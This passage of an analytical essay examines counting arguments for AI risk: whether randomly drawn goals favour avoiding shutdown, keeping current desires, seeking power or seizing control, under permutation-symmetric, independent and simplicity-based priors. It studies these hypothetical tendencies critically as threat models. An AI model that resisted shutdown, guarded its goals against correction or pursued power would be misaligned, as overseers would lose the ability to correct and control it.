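Suppose Dreamland has 96 states. With the four states inside the rooms, the agent then has 100 states in which it can spend its time in the long run. If all the rewards differ, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland for 96% of the permuted copies, and all of those copies favour going there. By the same reasoning used to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, most goals now favour going to Dreamland and counting sheep forever.

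Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case the danger is easy to remove, because developers can offer their AIs a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states of Dreamland are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If an agent would treat a hundred harmless states much like a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one entry on the list. (He also objects that facts about permuted goals tell us little about how a given agent will behave.)

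A defender could reply that the ways of staying on differ in respects an agent might care about, while the ways of counting sheep are much alike. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which differences matter to agents, and permutation symmetry doesn't support it. Some of the thousands of ways a Pac-Man player can survive might also be much alike, since they may differ only in which pellets are left.

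### Goals about histories

Changing the kind of thing that goals rank can have an even larger effect than splitting one outcome. Turner showed this with an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later choices no longer affect the image.

In a small version, the image has four pixels and the agent makes eleven moves. The agent compares dying on the first move with flipping the second pixel. If it stays alive, its ten remaining moves can produce 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 sequences of images. These sequences end in only eight images, because eleven flips always leave an odd number of pixels changed. The table assumes a symmetric prior without ties and a final state that also records whether the agent is alive.

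| What goals rank | Entries available after dying | Entries available after flipping the second pixel | Share of goals that prefer dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Sequences of images | 1 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million |
| Sequences of images and actions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 50% |

When goals rank sequences of images and actions, a dead agent's choices still count as different outcomes even though they have no effect. Dying then leaves as many outcomes available as surviving, so the tendency to survive disappears. Turner concluded that an agent with random utilities over such histories would seem to twitch at random. By contrast, ranking sequences of images alone instead of final states makes the tendency far stronger, and the gap widens as the number of moves grows.

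Turner thought goals over states or observations were more relevant, because the goals people might want to give an AI have structure. A utility function that takes actions into account can reward any series of movements. It is much harder to write a reward over the states of Pac-Man that makes the player circle the level counterclockwise.

One critic answered that we can add a log of the agent's actions to any environment without changing anything else in it. Each state then includes the agent's whole history, so a symmetric prior over states no longer favours survival. The critic found it strange that such a small part of the world could make this difference. Turner replied that the log would have to record the choices of an agent that had been blown up, which an ordinary object like a security camera could not do. He also pointed out that goals from the original environment give the same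 reward to any two states that differ only in the log, so those goals still favour survival.

The critic noted that no special device is needed if the environment's laws are deterministic and reversible. The complete state then contains enough information to work out what the agent did, at least when different actions have different effects. Turner agreed that an agent that observes everything in a reversible environment is in essentially the same position as one whose goals rank histories of actions.

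Their disagreement is about whether entries that differ only in the agent's past actions must share a utility. Goals favour survival if such entries must share a utility, but not if each entry gets its own independent utility. Turner has since described his analysis as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because the reward function used in training is not the trained system's goal.

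### Independent desires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for so many goals that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests this claim on an imaginary superintelligence named Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Her desires amount to a utility function over possible worlds.

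Gallow makes three assumptions about Sia's random desires. Her expected satisfaction is the same for every world. For each world, her actual satisfaction is as likely to be above this expected level by a given amount as below it by the same amount. How well one world satisfies her is independent of how well any other does.

Gallow also has to decide how much detail the worlds include. He calls a decision "small world" if two different actions could result in the same world, and "grand world" if each world's description includes which action Sia took. He thinks grand worlds are right for a forecast about real AI, because an agent can care about its own actions. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to stop to seize the world's resources, and a list that leaves out her actions ignores that possibility.

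On these assumptions, if Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. So if her desires are random and she chooses once between disempowering humanity and leaving it alone, she is no more likely to prefer one than the other. This resembles Turner's result for histories that include actions. With *n* options in a grand-world decision, each has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of being her favourite (at least 25% for three options).

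Gallow does find some biases when there are more options or several stages. If desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she has three actions. One leads to a known world, and the other two each lead to one of a hundred equally likely worlds, with no world shared between them. The value of an uncertain action is an average of a hundred independent desires, so it varies only a tenth as much as the value of the known world. The known world is therefore usually much better or much worse than both alternatives. Sia prefers it 48% of the time and each uncertain action 26% of the time.

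Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, today's is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits 90% of the time. She is biased towards keeping her present desires for the same reason. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. She has two worlds to choose from if she keeps them, but only one if she changes them. If the desirability of each world has the same distribution, she keeps them two times out of three.

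However, a bias towards more choices can work against survival. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. Other things being equal, random desires favour playing, because playing opens up more plans. Replying to comments on his argument, Gallow acknowledged that there are more plans that keep options open, but that these plans also tend to leave more to chance. These two features bias Sia's choice in opposite directions, and he did not know which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

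A critic of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), agreed with this conclusion but objected to the assumption of independence. The critic argued that, in practice, agents should value similar worlds similarly. For example, a person who enjoys a sunny holiday will probably enjoy the same holiday with one more cloud in the sky.

We can see how much similarity matters by returning to the list with one acceptable outcome and nine bad ones, each split into 100 variants. Suppose the utilities all follow the same normal distribution, are independent between groups, and are correlated among variants of the same bad outcome.

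| Correlation between variants of the same outcome | Share of goals that rank the acceptable outcome first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10% |

Splitting still lowers the acceptable share when the variants have similar utilities. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the share is only about a quarter of what it would be if the variants shared a utility, because an optimizer picks the best variant, and the best of a hundred slightly different variants is often noticeably better than the average one. To get a share close to 10%, we have to assume that agents are almost indifferent between the variants.

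### When one option includes another

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals than Gallow does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if its prior meets three conditions. The prior must have permutation symmetry, and it must be *regular*, meaning it gives nonzero probability to every region with volume in the space of utilities. It must also give zero probability to complete indifference, because an agent that values all outcomes equally has no goals. Utilities need not be independent or have any particular distribution.

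Tarsney's agents choose between branches of a decision tree that ends in a finite number of outcomes. Each branch makes a set of *lotteries* available, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he proves results for several meanings of "wider".

Suppose one branch offers every lottery that another does, and at least one more. An agent that has random goals and breaks ties at random is then strictly more likely to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch's set of lotteries also extends beyond the smaller one's in every direction, the agent chooses the larger branch with probability 1, because there it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

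These two results hold even without permutation symmetry. Tarsney's proof of the first needs only regularity, and his proof of the second needs only that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. So both results still hold under large changes in how we weight goals, as long as the list of outcomes stays fixed.

The list of outcomes still matters. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealization, survival offers an agent every lottery that death does and usually more, because a living agent can choose to do nothing. But this requires "the agent was destroyed" and "the agent survived and did nothing" to count as the same outcome whenever the rest of the world turns out the same. On a list of grand worlds they are always different outcomes, so neither survival nor death offers every lottery that the other does. Gathering free information is similar. An agent that learns something can always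 act as if it hadn't, so learning never reduces the lotteries available to it unless the list distinguishes agents that gathered the information from agents that did not.

Most real choices open some possibilities while closing others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Permutation symmetry allows more comparisons because it lets us relabel the outcomes first. If one branch contains a relabelled copy of another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose it. But the extra lotteries in the larger branch may not make it more likely to be chosen. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The down branch contains a copy of the up branch with A and B exchanged, plus one more lottery. Yet the agent goes up whenever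 it prefers A to B, so it still chooses each branch with probability 1/2. Tarsney proves that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger branch if the relabelled copy lies strictly inside it, with some margin in every direction.

He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of branches and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His counterexample compares two abilities. One is to rule out a single outcome and leave the rest equally likely. The other is to make a single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows:

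| Ability | Agent that gives one outcome 0 and the rest 1 | Agent that gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A prior can put almost all its probability on either kind of agent and still be symmetric and regular. Symmetry therefore does not rank the two abilities, for the same reason that it did not determine how many agents were cautious about gambles.

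Tarsney's results are most informative about an AI that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his model, no agent could do better than having absolute power, whatever its utilities, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The results are less informative about an AI in a world with many other powerful agents, where seeking power has downsides and means giving up some desirable outcomes. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random. He also notes that absolute power may be impossible if the list of outcomes is detailed enough. For example, an AI that has seized control of the world can no longer bring about a world in which it never tried to seize control.

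## Weighting goals by simplicity

Permutation symmetry treats all the outcomes on a finite list alike. If goals are represented as programs, however, there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal weight. The usual choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives shorter programs more weight. The share of goals that count as acceptable then depends on how many bits it takes to write an acceptable goal, and on the language used.

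### From coin flips to short programs

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a goal *g*, the length in bits of its shortest program, is:

*K<sub>U</sub>*(*g*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *g*}

Here *U* is the computer, or equivalently the programming language, that runs the program *p*, and |*p*| is the program's length. A simplicity prior gives *g* a weight of 2<sup>−*K*(*g*)</sup>, so each extra bit of *K*(*g*) halves the weight.

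This looks like favouritism towards short programs, but we can also derive it by treating all long strings of bits equally. Suppose a computer reads a string of fair coin flips from left to right and stops once it has read a complete program. So that it can tell when to stop, no program may be the beginning of another. A toy language with four goals could look like this:

| Program | Goal | Three-bit strings that begin with the program | Share of strings |
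|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 10 | B | 100, 101 | 1/4 |
| 110 | C | 110 | 1/8 |
| 111 | D | 111 | 1/8 |

The same is true of longer strings. Of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, 2<sup>*n*−*L*</sup> begin with a given program of length *L*, so the program's share is 2<sup>−*L*</sup> whatever *n* is.

Several programs can output the same goal, and adding up their shares gives the goal's *algorithmic probability*. Müller states in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that this sum is within a constant factor of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the shortest program's share roughly estimates the total. Some strings make the computer run forever without any output, so the shares of all goals add up to less than 1, and we have to rescale them to get a probability measure.

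### Lines and lookup tables

The coin-flip derivation came up in a 2024 dispute about AI risk. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had criticized counting arguments, partly because they thought similar reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks will memorize their training data and fail on anything new. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things.

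His example was a set of data points that lie on a straight line. If we count functions, there is only one way to learn the line and a great many ways to memorize the points, because a program that memorizes them can give any answers elsewhere. But a huge number of programs implement the line, since anyone can add comments or other useless material to the simplest one.

Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long. If the rule for the line needs 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, which gives 2<sup>900</sup> programs. If storing the points needs 600 bits, that leaves 400 for comments or arbitrary answers to new questions, which gives 2<sup>400</sup> programs. Programs that learn the line are 2<sup>500</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>) times as common as programs that store the points.

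Another participant applied the idea to goals. A specification that stops after "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If the AI takes its goal from whatever random bits come next, the short specification produces a random goal. We can describe the same strings as one short program with a random goal or as many longer programs, each with a particular goal, and their total weight is the same either way.

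Belrose and Pope's side objected that nobody can give equal, non-zero probabilities to infinitely many strings, so weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption and not indifference. Hubinger answered that the indifference applies to each bit, and that the preference for short programs follows from it. The derivation is sound, but it depends on choosing to apply indifference to the bits of a program rather than to the weights of a network or the utilities of outcomes. That choice affects the resulting probabilities, as the method of drawing a random chord does in Bertrand's paradox.

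The other reply was that neural networks are not Turing machines, the idealized computers of this theory, and that there is no reason to expect conclusions about one to apply to the other. Hubinger said he had used Kolmogorov complexity only because it is easy to reason about, and that he was trying to show that his critics' counting was unsound. For real systems he usually prefers other priors, such as those favouring small circuits or fast programs. The critics doubted that there is always a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, and without one it is unclear how to count algorithms.

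The small network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled favoured simplicity in some sense, and networks in general may well do the same. But a forecast based on simplicity needs a definite meaning of "simple". Belrose and Pope pointed out that if it means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", then calling a goal simple just means calling it likely.

### Changing the language

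A result called the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. Suppose computer *U* can run programs written for computer *V* if we first give it a translator that is *c* bits long. If we put the translator in front of *V*'s shortest program for a goal, we get a program for *U* that outputs the same goal, so:

*K<sub>U</sub>*(*g*) ≤ *K<sub>V</sub>*(*g*) + *c*

A translator of length *d* in the other direction gives the same inequality with *U* and *V* swapped and *d* in place of *c*. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of *c* and *d*, and this limit is the same for every goal.

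The theorem is useful for prediction. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a sequence by weighting all the programs that fit the data so far by their simplicity. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of mistakes it makes on a deterministic computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language changes this bound only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. But a prior over goals is what somebody believes before seeing any evidence about a particular agent, so no long run of data makes the constant unimportant.

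Suppose goal A needs 200 bits and goal B needs 1,000. The simplicity prior gives A 2<sup>800</sup> times as much weight as B, or about 7 × 10<sup>240</sup> times. Now we design a new language in which the program "0" outputs B, and every old program still works if we put a 1 in front of it. B now needs one bit and A needs 201, so B has 2<sup>200</sup> times as much weight as A. Every other goal needs one more bit than before.

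The invariance theorem still holds. A translator that lets the old computer run the new language has to contain a description of the longer goal, so it is about 1,000 bits long, and the theorem allows description lengths to differ by that much.

A change of language can shrink the 800-bit gap between the two goals by at most *c* + *d*. The same goal is therefore simpler in both languages if the two translators together take fewer than 800 bits, which is only 100 characters of ordinary text. For a gap of a million bits, the translators could be far longer. Someone who claims that one goal is simpler than another should compare the gap with the length of the translators between the languages people might reasonably use.

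*counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the argument that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of a vast space of goals. In a discussion of this argument, one participant considered drawing an ideal agent's goal at random from programs, with shorter programs given more weight, and offered to bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the agent would not want catgirls. These odds correspond to about 20 bits, so the bet is good if the programs for such goals have a total weight below 2<sup>−20</sup>. It would be a bad bet if the programming language had a three-bit word for the goal. The participant thought somebody would have to build a lot into the weighting to get an agent that wants catgirls, and choosing a language with such a word is one way to do that.

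### The search for a natural language

Most people would say it is cheating to use a language with a special short word for one complicated goal. Müller tried to express this intuition mathematically.

Müller's own example of cheating starts with a string *s* produced by a million coin tosses. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no program for *s* that is much shorter than *s* itself, so the string's algorithmic probability is about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. Müller defines a second computer that prints *s* when it reads a 0, and behaves like the ordinary computer after it reads a 1. On this computer, the probability of *s* is more than one half. The second computer seems unnatural, but it can run every program the ordinary one can, and the theory provides no obvious reason to prefer either.

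Müller noticed that the unnatural computer is much harder to imitate than the ordinary one. The ordinary computer needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one, which can imitate the ordinary computer after reading a single 1. He therefore imagined a random walk among all universal computers, which can each imitate any other. At each step, a random bit turns the current computer into another one that it can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, we could measure how natural a computer is by how often the walk visits it, without having to choose a language.

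Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructed an endless sequence of computers in which the *i*th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2<sup>−*i*</sup>. The chance of following the whole sequence is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 29%, so the walk may leave and never return. He compared the sequence to a computer virus, because each computer mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

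The walk does settle if we restrict it to certain sets of computers. But consistently renaming the strings that the computers in such a set print gives another set that works equally well. Renaming matters because somebody has to decide which string stands for which thing. A physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two descriptions may differ in complexity.

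A prior that stayed the same under every renaming of strings would have to give infinitely many strings the same probability, which could only be zero. A uniform distribution over an infinite list is impossible for the same reason. Müller concludes that all attempts to eliminate the dependence on a language must fail. For goals, a renaming can swap the descriptions of a paperclip maximizer's goal and some acceptable goal, which also swaps their weights.

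### An agent afraid to disobey

Leike and Hutter found that a language can cause serious trouble even if it has short translators to and from an ordinary language, so requiring such translators does not exclude every troublesome language. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This prior is over environments rather than goals, but it depends on the choice of language in the same way.

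Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that looks completely normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a language that makes this environment very probable. If it is 100 times as probable as all the normal environments together, the agent expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

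The agent never learns that this belief is wrong, because the punishing environment and the normal ones look the same as long as it obeys. Leike and Hutter call the prior *dogmatic*. With the right choice of policy, an AIXI that is rewarded for predicting bits gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

In the "do nothing" example, a program for the ordinary language needs at most seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. A translator that runs dogmatic programs in the ordinary language has to describe the ordinary computer, the policy and the threshold of 0.01, and each description can be short. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they point out that requiring short translators only moves the choice to the reference language used to measure the translators' length.

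An agent with a dogmatic prior can do better if it explores by trying actions that currently look unpromising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests one such method, Thompson sampling, to ease the problem. Someone with a bad prior over an AI's goals also needs new evidence, but has to get that evidence from the AI or from how its developers trained it.

### How many bits human values need

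Yudkowsky argues in *complexity of value* that no short program in an ordinary programming language would give an AI acceptable preferences, unless the program has the AI work out what people want. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These don't seem to reduce to one another, and Yudkowsky does not think the list would fit on a page of Python code.

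To show where the bits come from, he imagines a programmer trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some corrections it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not imply.

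Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts about the world. He thinks reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection gave people enough of this core to find fruit and avoid snakes, and people later used it to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that gives good answers to one set of moral questions may fail on the next set.

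Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect values to be incompressible because most strings are. There are 2<sup>8,000</sup> strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 2<sup>7,920</sup> descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so fewer than one string in 10<sup>24</sup> can be shortened by even ten bytes. This is itself a counting argument, and it assumes that human values are like a string drawn uniformly at random. A short program can print the first thousand bytes of π, even though they look random. Yudkowsky's other evidence does not depend on this assumption. He points to failed attempts to reduce all value to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce it to pleasure.

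A very small Turing machine, perhaps with 100 states, might pick out human values by simulating evolution repeatedly until it produced a species much like ours. Human values would then have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because *K* ignores how long a program runs. Yudkowsky excludes this program from his thesis because it would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis is therefore about specifications that developers could reliably find and acceptably use, and we can't directly infer from it the weight of acceptable goals under a prior based on *K*.

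In a 2010 post, Wei Dai separated complex values from complex futures. He later questioned whether human values are complex at all. He agreed that evolution left people with complicated motives, but if our values are the ones we would endorse after enough reflection, we might treat many of these motives as behaviour rather than values. Boredom is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of something a good future needs. Dai said that he gets bored but saw no clear reason to turn this into a preference, and sometimes wished he got bored less easily.

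One commenter thought a simple result was unlikely from the start. A brain contains a lot of information, the commenter argued, and expecting it all to reduce to a short summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid. Dai replied that at least some of this information is surely irrelevant to what a person values, such as how easily they become addicted to gambling or the urge to curse that some people with Tourette syndrome have. He asked for a further argument that a substantial part of it is relevant.

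Another commenter argued that even a value system that sounds simple, such as maximizing pleasure, leaves many questions open. Should we add up pleasure or average it? Do two identical copies of a mind count twice? Is a being ten times as valuable if the number that records its pleasure is ten times as large? Dai answered that this makes every value system complex, so it gives no reason to think human values take many more bits than a pleasure maximizer's. When comparing weights, the difference in length matters more than the absolute length, because bits that every goal needs cancel out.

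### Starting from a model of the world

All goals about the real world need many bits to specify what they refer to. A program that scores worlds by their paperclips has to identify paperclips, and one that scores them by how people fare has to identify people. An AI that already has a detailed model of the world could use what the model contains, so its goal might need far fewer additional bits.

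The *conditional* complexity *K*(*g* | *W*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal *g* when it can consult the model *W*. If we describe the model first and then the goal, we get:

*K*(*g*) ≤ *K*(*W*) + *K*(*g* | *W*) + constant

Suppose that, without a model, describing paperclips takes 500 bits and describing what people want takes 8,000. The simplicity prior then favours the paperclip goal by a factor of 2<sup>7,500</sup>. Now suppose an AI's model contains a million numbered concepts, including "paperclip" and "what people want". Picking out either one takes about 20 bits, so the two goals get the same weight. These numbers are invented, and the equal weighting depends mostly on the assumption that the model has a single, accurate concept of what people want. If that concept is missing or its boundaries are slightly wrong, describing what people want again takes more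 bits than describing paperclips.

One participant in the exchange with Belrose and Pope thought that serious arguments about the rarity of good goals had always been about complexity relative to some model of the world, not uniform draws from all possible functions. The participant called these arguments dubious too, because they assume that an AI has a separate place for its goal and rely on a guess about how its model represents things.

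Hubinger has compared two ways for an AI to have the goals its developers intended. The AI can contain the goals itself, as Christ wanted what God wanted, or it can point to a description of them in its model of the world and follow that, as Martin Luther followed the Bible. Hubinger counted essentially one AI of the first type but several of the second, because there are different ways to point to the description. Goals represented by pointers may therefore get more weight, but different pointers may also lead to different behaviour.

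### What these people would want on reflection

The phrase "what these people would want on reflection" has 42 characters, or 336 bits at eight bits per character. If it works as a goal, the weight of the acceptable set could be vastly larger than 2<sup>−8,000</sup>. Yudkowsky allows for this possibility, but he calls such goals "meta" solutions and limits his thesis to goals that state directly what is good. He also considers it an unsolved problem to find a simple rule that turns observations of people into their true values.

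The phrase is short because an English speaker supplies the meaning of its words. "These people" might mean everyone alive, or it might include animals, future generations or only the AI's developers. "On reflection" might mean after an hour of thought or after a thousand years of changing one's own mind. If people still disagree after reflecting, there also has to be a way to combine their wishes. Suppose there are ten such questions with four possible answers each. Settling all of them adds only 20 bits, so the goal stays short, but there are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 versions of it. A simplicity prior gives these versions equal weight because they all have the same length, so it cannot be used to separate the acceptable ones from the rest.

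In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant expected to begin any self-modification by protecting his values against simplification, while Dai might begin by weakening that protection. The two could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that people could diverge even if they only thought, because they start with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions.

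So the phrase is short, at least for an AI that understands people well. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much its versions differ and on the standard used. If every version leads to a world that most people would be glad to live in, they all meet a standard such as "no catastrophe". If the standard is 90% of the best achievable value, only a few versions might meet it, or different ones might depending on who applies it.

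### Separating wants from mistakes

The word "want" is also a problem because people make mistakes, so their behaviour does not directly reveal what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an AI could work out what a person wants by looking for the simplest explanation of everything the person does.

The model describes a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI knows the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and has to find the pair (*p*, *R*) behind it. But many pairs produce the same policy. The table gives five explanations, with invented lengths, of someone who keeps trying and failing to give up smoking.

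| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| To give up smoking | Sensibly, except during cravings | 12,000 |
| To keep smoking | Reverses the goal, then chooses sensibly except during cravings | 12,010 |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks what they want most | 10,050 |
| To do anything except what they do | Always picks what they want least | 10,050 |
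| Nothing | Acts the same way whatever they want | 10,050 |

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy, which here takes 10,000 bits. The three absurd explanations at the bottom come close to this minimum because a few simple operations turn the policy into each of them, such as giving the person a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. With these lengths, a simplicity prior favours each absurd explanation over the sensible one by a factor of 2<sup>1,950</sup>.

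Weighting goals by simplicity also does little to rule out that the person wants the opposite of what we think. Reversing both the person's goal and the way they choose actions leaves their behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description. An AI that adopted the reversed goal and pursued it competently would work against the person. More observation cannot help, because the AI in this model already knows everything the person would do.

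Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible if the language can express those simple operations briefly. As with Müller's computers, one can design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible explanation, and the result fails for that language. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality, which vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

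People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for an AI. One might be that a person who calmly and repeatedly expresses regret about an action has made a mistake. This assumption is easy to state to an AI that already understands regret, but somebody has to choose it, because what people say about their regrets is also behaviour, and the absurd explanations fit it equally well.

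### Adding up the acceptable set

The acceptable share is the weight of the acceptable set divided by the weight of all goals. The weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its members, so a set can have much more weight than any particular long goal in it.

Suppose an ideal specification takes 8,000 bits and has no shorter equivalent, so its weight is 2<sup>−8,000</sup>. Suppose also that every 8,000-bit string specifies a different goal. The table shows the total weight of the acceptable specifications of this length.

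| What people can tolerate | Acceptable specifications | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 2<sup>−8,000</sup> |
| Any values for the last 3,000 bits | 2<sup>3,000</sup> | 2<sup>−5,000</sup> |
| Errors in up to a tenth of the bits, anywhere | about 2<sup>3,746</sup> | about 2<sup>−4,254</sup> |

Tolerance enormously raises the total weight of acceptable goals, but the total remains tiny. A single short acceptable goal would raise it much more. If one version of "what these people would want on reflection" is acceptable and takes 356 bits to describe, the acceptable set has a weight of at least 2<sup>−356</sup>, however long the other acceptable goals are. To show that the set has little weight, one must therefore rule out short acceptable goals, not just show that one particular description of human values is long.

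Favouring simple goals can raise or lower the acceptable share. Suppose there is one goal of 10 bits and 1,000 goals of 20 bits.

| Which goals are acceptable | Share with equal weights | Share with a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|
| The short goal only | 0.1% | 51% |
| The 1,000 longer goals only | 99.9% | 49% |

The share of goals that count as acceptable depends heavily on whether the shortest goals do, and this depends on the standard for acceptability. "Do nothing" is probably short in most languages. If it takes 10 bits and counts as acceptable because it avoids catastrophe, acceptable goals have a total weight of at least 1/1,024, even if human values are extremely complex. "Do nothing" would fail any standard that requires the AI to be useful.

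Limited tasks might also have short acceptable specifications. In the discussion of his post, Dai suggested that an AI that only has to make a cheeseburger could have a utility function that penalizes anything of consequence that crosses a geographical boundary, except a cheeseburger. Yudkowsky is less confident that limits of this kind are easy to state. One of his examples is an AI that should paint all cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars.

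Turner has suggested that most of the weight under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions might fall on goals that lead to power-seeking. A short program can't list a separate score for every possible history of the universe, so it often has to use a general rule, such as adding up points over time. An agent with such a rule can usually earn more points by surviving longer and controlling more resources. Whether that makes its goal unacceptable depends on what earns the points and on whether people can still switch the agent off.

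## Looking for a measure that is not arbitrary

A simplicity prior depends on a choice of language, a flat density on a choice of coordinates, and permutation symmetry on a choice of which outcomes to list. Someone who wants to claim that acceptable goals are rare might try to avoid these choices by finding a measure that follows from the problem. They could also argue that the choices don't matter because acceptable goals are rare under every reasonable measure.

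### Jaynes's answer to the chord problem

Bertrand's three ways of drawing a random chord gave probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that only 1/2 is right. Bertrand did not say how large the circle is, where it lies or which way the observer faces. Jaynes reasoned that if the question has an answer, it can't depend on these details, so the distribution of chords must stay the same when we resize, move or turn the circle.

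Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Rotating the circle doesn't change the problem, so the chords' midpoints must be equally common in every direction from the centre. To describe how far the midpoints lie from the centre, let the circle have radius 1 and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a midpoint is within a distance *x* of the centre.

For the second symmetry, we draw a smaller circle of radius *a* around the same centre. A straw that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each. If the small circle's chords are to look like a scaled-down copy of the large one's, then

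*F*(*ax*) = *F*(*a*)*F*(*x*)

This forces *F*(*x*) to equal *x*<sup>*q*</sup> for some positive number *q*. Random endpoints don't fit this form, so Jaynes ruled out 1/3. A random point on a radius fits with *q* = 1, and a random midpoint fits with *q* = 2. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is within 1/2 of the centre, so the probability is (1/2)<sup>*q*</sup>. Depending on *q*, this can still be anything between 0 and 1.

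We can find *q* by moving the circle. We identify a straw by its direction and its distance from the centre, and moving the circle changes that distance by an amount that depends only on the direction. The distribution can stay the same only if all distances are equally likely, which means that *q* = 1 and the probability is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The lengths of the chords formed by the 128 straws that landed across it closely matched the prediction. Jaynes argued that any other distribution would give different results for circles in slightly different places, and that a person who can't be sure of hitting the circle lacks the skill to produce those differences. He granted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution.

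### Other answers from the same symmetries

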